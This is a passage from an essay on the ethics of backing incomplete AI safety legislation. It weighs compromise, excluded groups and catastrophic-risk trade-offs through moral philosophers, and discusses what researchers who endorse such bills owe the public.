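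The history of hens' cages in Europe gives each of them some support. In 1999 the European Union passed a law that banned the barest cages from 2012 but still let farmers use larger ones with a perch and a nest. Cages survived in a more respectable form, as Francione might have predicted. But campaigners didn't lose interest. About 1.4 million people later signed a petition against all cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose an end to them by 2023, but it missed that deadline.

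In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), Francione accepted some partial prohibitions as steps towards abolition, as long as they ended a significant form of exploitation and didn't replace it with a supposedly kinder one. His position is close to Watt's distinction between banning some wrongs and regulating others, although the two writers started from very different moral views.

The worry about respectability applies to AI if a company can advertise that it complies with the law. A customer may take "compliant with SB 53" to mean that a model is safe, when it may mean only that the developer published a plan and followed it. The experiments on crowding out suggest that such reassurance can reduce demand for stronger rules. It is therefore reasonable to ask supporters of a partial law to challenge this advertising when they see it.

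### Silence, protection and people outside the bargain

The moral case for supporting an AI law is strongest when the law doesn't address the harms it leaves lawful. Releasing a dangerous model was already lawful before SB 53, and the legislature can still forbid it. Supporters of SB 53 left that wrong in place, as did Finnis's legislator, who could protect some people but not others.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is harder to defend in this way, because it would take existing powers from the states. Finnis's discussion of government budgets is a closer comparison. He thinks a legislator may vote for a budget that contains some immoral spending if she has tried to remove that spending, has condemned it publicly, and must accept or reject the budget as a whole. By the same reasoning, she could vote for the FRONTIER Act for the sake of its audits after trying to remove its limit on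 state laws. She couldn't use this defence if she had asked for the limit herself.

Finnis was uneasy about his own conclusion. He asked whether anyone could fairly vote for a good budget that also paid for gas ovens to kill Jews, and left the question open. His example suggests that some clauses are so bad that a legislator should reject any bill containing them, but limits on state reporting rules are nowhere near that bad.

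It also matters whose interests a group gives up in a compromise. If a union accepts a weak rule on workplace AI in return for a pay rise, the members affected can replace its leaders. A safety group that accepts weaker protection for chatbot users is bargaining with other people's interests. The adults who could lose protection under the July bill's limit on state reporting rules had no part in the negotiations.

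Harte's argument gives supporters a reason to look closely at why a bill leaves these people out. Sometimes the reason is practical, as when legislators cover the largest developers first because their models are the most dangerous. But legislators may also leave out prisoners, migrants or mentally ill people because few voters will complain. Before endorsing the bill, supporters can at least consult organisations that represent the excluded group. If the group would rather have the partial law than nothing, the charge that supporters have abandoned it is much weaker. If the group objects, supporters may still endorse the bill, but they shouldn't claim to speak for the group.

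### Trading present harms against catastrophe

The hardest bargains protect some people from a catastrophe by removing other people's protection from harms that are already happening. Suppose a federal law would lower the chance of a disaster killing a million people by 0.01 percentage points, saving 100 lives on average, but would also override state rules that would have saved 20 lives. Someone who counted only lives would support the law.

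Even if we accept this way of weighing the law, the calculation is unreliable, because nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of an AI disaster. If the true change were below 0.002 percentage points, the law would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The 20 deaths are easier to estimate, and advocates who have spent years worrying about catastrophe may be too confident in their estimate of the lives saved.

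The law may also be unfair. It makes everyone a little safer, including the people who lose the protection of state rules, but they alone bear the resulting harm. Finnis would not let a legislator choose their deaths as a means of saving others, though he might let her accept the loss as a side effect if she had no other way to get the law passed. Under Lepora and Goodin's approach, she could weigh the gain against the wrong, but she would still be complicit in it.

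Suppose instead that a law protected children from harmful chatbots but barred states from regulating frontier models. The families it helped would be easy to identify, and they could thank the legislators who voted for it. It would put almost everyone else at risk too, as well as people not yet born, who can't lobby or vote. Legislators may therefore find this trade more tempting than the reverse, although it could do far more harm.

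Before accepting either trade, supporters should check that it is necessary. Watt suggests that legislators can sometimes leave a controversial subject out of a bill so that they can agree on the rest. The Great American AI Act shows that this can work. Its June draft threatened state child-protection laws, but the July bill spared them and still kept strong federal duties on catastrophic risk, so anyone who had defended losing those laws as necessary for safety would have been wrong.

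### What a supporter should say

People who endorse a law have a duty not to mislead others about it. In *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*, Alida Liberman (2019) sets conditions for supporting something for its good features without also endorsing its bad ones. The public must see the good and bad features as separable, the good must clearly outweigh the bad, and no better alternative can offer the same good. The supporter must also oppose the bad features and do her best to prevent others from thinking that she endorses them.

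Liberman designed her account for endorsements that have no serious consequences, such as one more signature on a petition that already has two million, so it doesn't settle how a legislator should cast a deciding vote. But it suits a researcher who adds her name to an open letter about an AI bill. Her signature will rarely change whether the bill passes, so she is mainly responsible for what she tells people by signing. If the letter calls the bill "comprehensive" and she knows the bill requires no outside audits, she should ask the organisers to change the word. If they refuse, she can publish her own statement or decline to sign.

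Researchers have a stronger duty than most supporters not to overstate what a law does, because other people rely on their judgement. Few voters can tell whether a safety framework would stop a dangerous model from being released. If a well-known researcher calls a disclosure law "the protection we need", many voters will reasonably believe that the danger is under control. She may praise the law warmly and leave others to point out its minor faults, but she shouldn't describe it as sufficient if she thinks it isn't.

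A researcher who supports an incomplete bill should be open about its serious gaps, even when that might lose the bill some votes. If she hides one to help the bill pass, she decides for legislators and the public what they may know about a danger to themselves. She also makes her later warnings less believable, because opponents of the next bill will quote what she said about this one.

It is harder to be candid in a campaign than in a single statement. Finnis thought voting for a flawed candidate could be right but campaigning for one usually wasn't, since a campaigner can hardly promote a candidate effectively while publicly rejecting his worst policies. An advocacy group running advertisements for a partial AI law has a similar problem, because an advertisement that lists the law's gaps won't persuade many people. The group can still avoid claims it knows to be false and publish a full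 account of the gaps where journalists and legislators will find it.

A researcher at an AI company could lose her job for publicly criticising a weak bill that her employer supports. She isn't obliged to comment on every law, and silence misleads people much less than praise does. But if the company wants to use her name in support of the bill, she can agree on the condition that the endorsement includes a sentence about what the bill leaves undone.
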